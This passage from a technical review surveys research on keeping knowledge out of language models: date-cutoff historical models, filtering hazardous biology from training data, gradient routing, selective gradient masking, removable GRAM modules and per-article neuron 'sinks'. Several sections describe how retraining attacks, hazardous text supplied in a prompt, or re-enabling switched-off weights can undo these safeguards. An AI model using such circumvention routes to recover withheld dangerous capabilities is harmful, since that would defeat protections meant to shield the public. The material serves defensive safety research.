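A prompt can also ask a model to play someone who knows less than it does. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as writers from particular times and places, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Their 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions test whether a model declines to answer what nobody knew at the time, and recent commercial models scored above 90% on the group that includes these.

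Writing a new passage in character was harder. GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The models did use the description of the writer, since giving GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions lowered its score from 68.0 to 54.3. They were also good at period style. When GPT-6 Astra was asked for a text from 1884, a classifier trained to date writing usually placed the result within four years of that date.

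But the models tended to overdo the differences between the period and our own, with too many thees and thous and exaggeratedly pious women. A writer in 1884 could not have known which habits would later seem strange, so the model's knowledge of the present apparently affects what it writes, even when the text contains no fact from after 1884. Underwood and colleagues nevertheless think that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on such differences, rather than from models with no knowledge of the present. That may be right for role-play, where only the text matters, but such reflection wouldn't help with a forecasting test.

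### Models that never read the later text

The alternative is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that a modern model fine-tuned on old text has no real cutoff, because its earlier training already covered what came later.

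Even these models contain some later information. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can cause such leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publication series that the archive had dated by their first volume.

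They then asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. A strictly correct answer had to give the right year and some information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strictly correct | Events after the cutoff, strictly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 288,000 examples | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The low figures for later events are encouraging, but TypewriterLM could recall few events of any period, which limits what it could leak. The test also found no strictly correct leak in Talkie, although its developers had seen that it had information about the war. A better sign is that both models assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs than to descriptions of earlier events, whereas a modern model shows no such drop.

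Keeping a model ignorant makes it less capable. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but on modern web text. Talkie did worse on standard tests, and leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the difference. They blame the subjects covered by old texts and errors in transcribing scanned pages. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions.

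In *Chronologic*, each approach did better on a different test. The untuned version of Talkie was better than the modern open models at assigning a higher probability to authentic passages than to false ones. When models had to write their own passages, the tuned version scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. A model can evidently predict a period's writing well and still be poor at producing it on request.

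To test forecasting, researchers would need a capable model for each date they want to forecast from. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a family of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Qian and colleagues tested five of these models on their set of financial facts, and the models scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. The models presumably can't use knowledge of later events, but they also know too little about earlier ones to forecast usefully.

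## Building the separation in during training

The developers of Talkie and TypewriterLM filtered their training data by date, which is simple as long as archives date their documents correctly. A subject such as hazardous biology has no equivalent of a date, so somebody has to decide whether each of hundreds of millions of documents belongs to it.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and were kept. The strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A gentler version, which the team used only for the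 last 50 billion tokens, sent them to a small classifier, which kept almost half. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% of the questions right, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall.

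O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to their original direction. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

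The team concedes that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run 10,000. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in a prompt. Given the abstract of a paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

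Filtering also seems to do little to reduce toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge. They also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often raised its scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the model became more familiar with biology in general.

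### Why labels are the weak point

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 hazardous ones. The classifier would miss 200 of these and throw out the other 9,800, along with about 12,500 harmless documents. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 200 but also throw out more harmless text.

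Many documents also mix subjects, as when an article about a medicine explains some cell biology. A developer who labels whole documents has to keep or remove both parts. Shilov and colleagues worry that missed documents will matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. With filtering, the model trains on missed documents like any others, and nothing limits where it stores what it learns from them.

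### Controlling which weights learn

*LACUNA* ended by suggesting that developers confine sensitive data to chosen weights from the start. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. The method changes the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how each weight should change to reduce the error on a piece of text. Ordinarily, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing limits this by multiplying the training signal by a mask that depends on the text.

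For a single activation $a$ and mask $m$, the network computes

$$a' = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant in the backward pass. So $a'$ equals $a$ whatever the mask, and the model's prediction doesn't change. But the learning signal that reaches $a$ shrinks by the factor $m$. With $m = 0$, the text teaches nothing to the weights that produce $a$, except through other paths.

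To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues use this in three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train on everything, but on chosen tokens in the forget set, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

Their main test trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland. When all these stories were labelled, the model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

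The method can also deal with text that nobody has labelled, which Cloud and colleagues explain by an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories first builds features for forests in the extra neurons. These features then become active on unlabelled forest stories too and help to predict them. This reduces the error on those stories, so training does less to build the same features in the original neurons.

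In a second experiment, absorption extended to related tokens. The team trained a model with 303 million weights, routing only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens whose output vectors pointed most nearly along that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. This is encouraging for cases where labels are incomplete, but it also means that a developer can't choose the boundary exactly, and would have trouble removing California while keeping Oregon.

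The results were less clean in a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights. The team routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the model's error more on general web text than on papers from the hazardous set. The team then repaired the model by training it on general text, and briefly retrained it on two hazardous documents. After this, its error was 0.182 higher than originally on the hazardous papers and 0.032 higher on web text. The rise on the hazardous papers was almost as large (0.171) when the team excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

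### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues made the separation stricter. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget set, and sort the training text into three groups. If biology is the subject to remove, the rules are these:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All weights active | Gradients of the general weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
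| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | Normal | Both |

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the model for this by making it predict some ordinary text without those weights during training.

Cloud's version blocks gradients at the activations, which also changes what earlier layers learn and still lets the forget set change some shared weights. Shilov's version calculates all the gradients as usual and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

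To measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the general weights, the team trained models with up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Larger models leaked less, though even the largest was tiny.

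Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence for absorption. In a model that had finished training with correct labels, they switched off all the masks and measured how strongly each text would move each set of weights. Spanish would have moved the reserved weights much more strongly than English, relative to their size. Both languages would have moved the general weights about equally, which is harder to reconcile with so little leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction in which a text moves the weights matters as well as how strongly it moves them.

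### Biology in Wikipedia

The main experiment trained a transformer with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wybitul and colleagues later reused this setup to study entanglement. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and included any mistakes it made. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved for biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

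The relearning test measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The table also shows how much training computation was effectively lost on other subjects. A loss of 6% means the ordinary model reached the same error on those subjects with 6% less computation.

| Method | Biology tokens to relearn | Loss on general subjects | Loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science |
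|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 6% | 38% |

The filters have negative losses because the filtered models spent the saved computation on more general text. (For masking, an appendix gives both 5% and 6%.)

Masking was as hard to reverse as the strict filter and did much less damage to the neighbouring subjects. The original training data, Wikipedia, contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning took two thirds as much. Still, reversing the masking took only 25 more steps of retraining than reversing the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one whose training was stopped early, so that both had the same error on general text. In the later stages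 of retraining, the two recovered at the same pace. Masking may therefore resist relearning partly because it makes the model slightly worse, and so slower to learn anything.

The number of tokens also depends heavily on the set-up. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, described at the start of the report, needed only 0.10 million tokens to catch up on medical papers. The figures are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how long an attacker would need with another model.

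One training run of this kind should yield two models, one with biology before deletion and one without it afterwards. But before deletion, the strictly masked model had learned only about as much biology as an ordinary model does in the first 15% of its training, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. Looser masks gave a better model before deletion, and deletion still removed most of the biology.

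### GRAM and its removable modules

A developer who wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else needs both versions to be good. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Next to the ordinary MLP in each layer, which they call the core, GRAM has a small extra MLP for every restricted subject. The layer's output is

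$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module learns from every virology batch, but the core and all the other shared weights learn from only some of them, half in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen while the model learns from such text. On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is also on in a fifth of the batches so that the core learns to work with and without an active module.

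In small models trained on children's stories, letting the shared weights learn from every restricted batch instead of none improved performance on the topics the developers wanted to keep. But it also left the models much better at predicting text on the deleted topics, because the shared weights held more of what the models knew about those topics.

### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one, the baseline, trained on all the data. Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and ends with an error of 2.50 on virology papers. With its virology module off, another model has an error of 2.68. If the baseline passed 2.68 at step 50,000, the other model's compute ratio on virology is 0.5. In general,

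$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{step at which the baseline reached this model's error}}{\text{step at which the baseline reached its own final error}}$$

with both steps read from a smooth curve fitted to the baseline's progress. A perfect access control would give at least 1 on everything the user may have and 0 on everything else.

Error typically falls quickly at first during training and then more and more slowly, as in the invented numbers above. A 7% rise in error can therefore be equivalent to losing half of the training, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the knowledge has gone.

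The table gives the ratios for models with 26 million weights, trained on stories about 48 topics. Four topics were restricted, and the results are averaged over cases where the model kept none of them or only one. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. DEMix is an older design that gives each domain its own MLP, with no shared core.

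| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scores very close to filtering in every column. A model that has never read a story about aliens still scores far above 0 on such stories, because predicting them mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. DEMix's low scores on removed topics don't show successful removal, because it scores poorly on everything. Poor general performance may also explain part of LoRA's lead on removed topics.

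### Four dual-use domains, and the rivalry with LoRA

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

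Their closest competitor was LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves a trained weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, it contains about 10 million weights. If $B$ has only 100 columns and $A$ only 100 rows, the correction contains 800,000. The team first trained a model on general text alone, then trained one adapter for each restricted domain on top of it. Deleting an adapter restores the filtered model exactly.

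GRAM and LoRA came close to data filtering in what they kept and what they removed, and general performance stayed near the baseline. Filtering needed five complete training runs to produce the five versions tested, while GRAM and LoRA each needed the computation of one. Retraining on about half a million tokens per domain mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, but not of the other methods. This was a mild attack that used less than a five-hundredth of the text O'Brien and colleagues used.

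In this setting LoRA has an advantage that the scores don't measure. If the labels are right, the weights that remain once the adapter is removed were never trained on restricted text, whereas GRAM's shared weights were trained on half of it. LoRA is also much simpler to add to an existing training process. Roland and colleagues point out that the small amount of restricted data suited LoRA, and that adapters may lack the capacity for more. When they built GRAM from adapters, or trained small MLPs the way they had trained the adapters, the results depended almost entirely on the training procedure rather than the shape of the module.

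With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one module at a time, whereas LoRA got worse in every category with all four adapters on. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one GRAM run offers sixteen configurations. The published results cover six of them (no module, each module alone, and all four), and extending those results to the other ten is a reasonable extrapolation.

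The other situation was missing labels. The team removed the labels from half of the data, treated that half as general text for filtering and LoRA, and let GRAM train on it with every module on. With all the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. This is the best evidence in the paper for GRAM over LoRA, but the team removed the labels at random. Real classifiers miss the documents that look least like the rest of the subject, and those are presumably the hardest for a module to absorb. In a blog post on the same work, Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

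### What happened in larger models

The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion, and tested the version that keeps only virology. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed domains fell, both before and after retraining.

The second trend is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the amount of text for retraining stayed the same while the original training grew a hundredfold. The team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion weights was out of line with the others, which the team blames on its settings.

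All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can help someone do anything. Nobody has yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, or whether that training would blur the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Why ordinary experts don't divide by subject

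Many large language models already consist of parts that are off most of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to earlier work that Roland and colleagues cite, learned routers do not reliably separate domains, so we can't rely on one expert to hold the biology.

Nothing in the training of a mixture-of-experts model requires an expert to specialise in a subject such as biology. The router learns to pick whichever experts reduce the error on the current token, and most tokens in a biology article are words like "the" and "because", which occur in text on any subject. Developers usually also train the router to spread the work evenly, which discourages it from using an expert only for biology. Even if one expert did specialise in biology, the attention layers and the other experts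 could still learn from the same articles.

Designs that do divide by subject therefore fix which expert trains on which data. DEMix does this, but each expert has to learn basic English from its own share of the text, which it can't do if its domain has little text. DEMix also works badly when labels are missing. In Cloud's experiments, the expert for general stories learned from the unlabelled forest stories, because the forest expert took no part in predicting them and so could not learn from them.

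*FlexOlmo* (2025) combines separate experts with a common starting point. Organisations that don't want to share their data each train an expert on it, and the finished model joins these experts to one trained on public text, without any joint training. Adding them improved results by 41% on average over the public expert alone. A user can leave out any of the added experts, and the remaining ones will not have seen its data. This suits data with clear owners better than a subject like virology, which appears in everybody's data.

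### A separate set of neurons for every article

Modules become impractical when someone might want to remove any of millions of things. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles its own combination of neurons. Their billion-weight model has 500 shared neurons in each layer and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks, and only these and the shared neurons are active while the model reads the article.

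The shared neurons' gradients are not masked, and Ghosal and colleagues argue that they don't need to be. Updates from other articles interfere with what the shared neurons learn about any one article. That article's sinks face far less interference, so they learn the facts specific to it first. This leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct, and whatever they had learned of those facts fades. Facts that many articles repeat keep being reinforced, so they stay in the shared neurons.

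To make the model forget an article, the team used the sinks of the most similar article in place of its own. The model then lost most of the facts that appear only in the forgotten article and kept those that also appear elsewhere, much like a model retrained without it. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation damaged both kinds of facts at about the same rate. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the model resisted a retraining attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

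Switching off an article's sinks works only while the developer controls the model, because the knowledge is still in the weights and anyone who has them can work out from the title which sinks to switch back on. Permanently zeroing the sinks would prevent this, but each one also serves about 75,000 other articles. A single deletion removes 1.25% of the pool of sinks, and half the pool would be gone after 55 requests. The design therefore seems better suited to handling takedown requests at a company than to releasing open weights.

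### Knowledge that a model can work out anyway

All of these methods depend on dividing the training text, and there may be no clean division between dangerous and useful biology, for the reasons given in the section on dependence. Cloud and colleagues think routing could isolate a narrower capability than a filter can, but concede that removing it may still unavoidably harm whatever depends on it. Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

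The Wikipedia model lost 38% of its training on neighbouring subjects when biology was masked, even though most of the text on those subjects was still used. Ghosal and colleagues found a group of facts that appear in only one article but that a model retrained without the article still predicted correctly. Such facts follow, at least roughly, from what the model learned elsewhere. In the terms of the section on dependence, they are in or near the deductive closure of the remaining knowledge, so it makes no difference which weights originally held them.

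This problem may be worse in larger models. The falling compute ratios compare each model with a baseline of the same size, and that baseline also improves as models grow. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. Some of this improvement must come from better English, and some may come from better guesses about virology, but an average error doesn't separate the two.

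None of the experiments on removing hazardous knowledge let a model reason at length before it answered, which is how a capable model would most likely reconstruct something it had never read. The largest models tested, those in *Deep Ignorance*, had 6.9 billion weights and no instruction training. The results of these experiments are therefore most convincing for facts that nobody could derive, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. They are much less convincing for practical know-how, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, where general biology and extended reasoning may be enough. One could test this by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same general textbooks, plenty of time to reason and a set of problems from the subject that was filtered out, then measuring how much the gap between their scores narrows.
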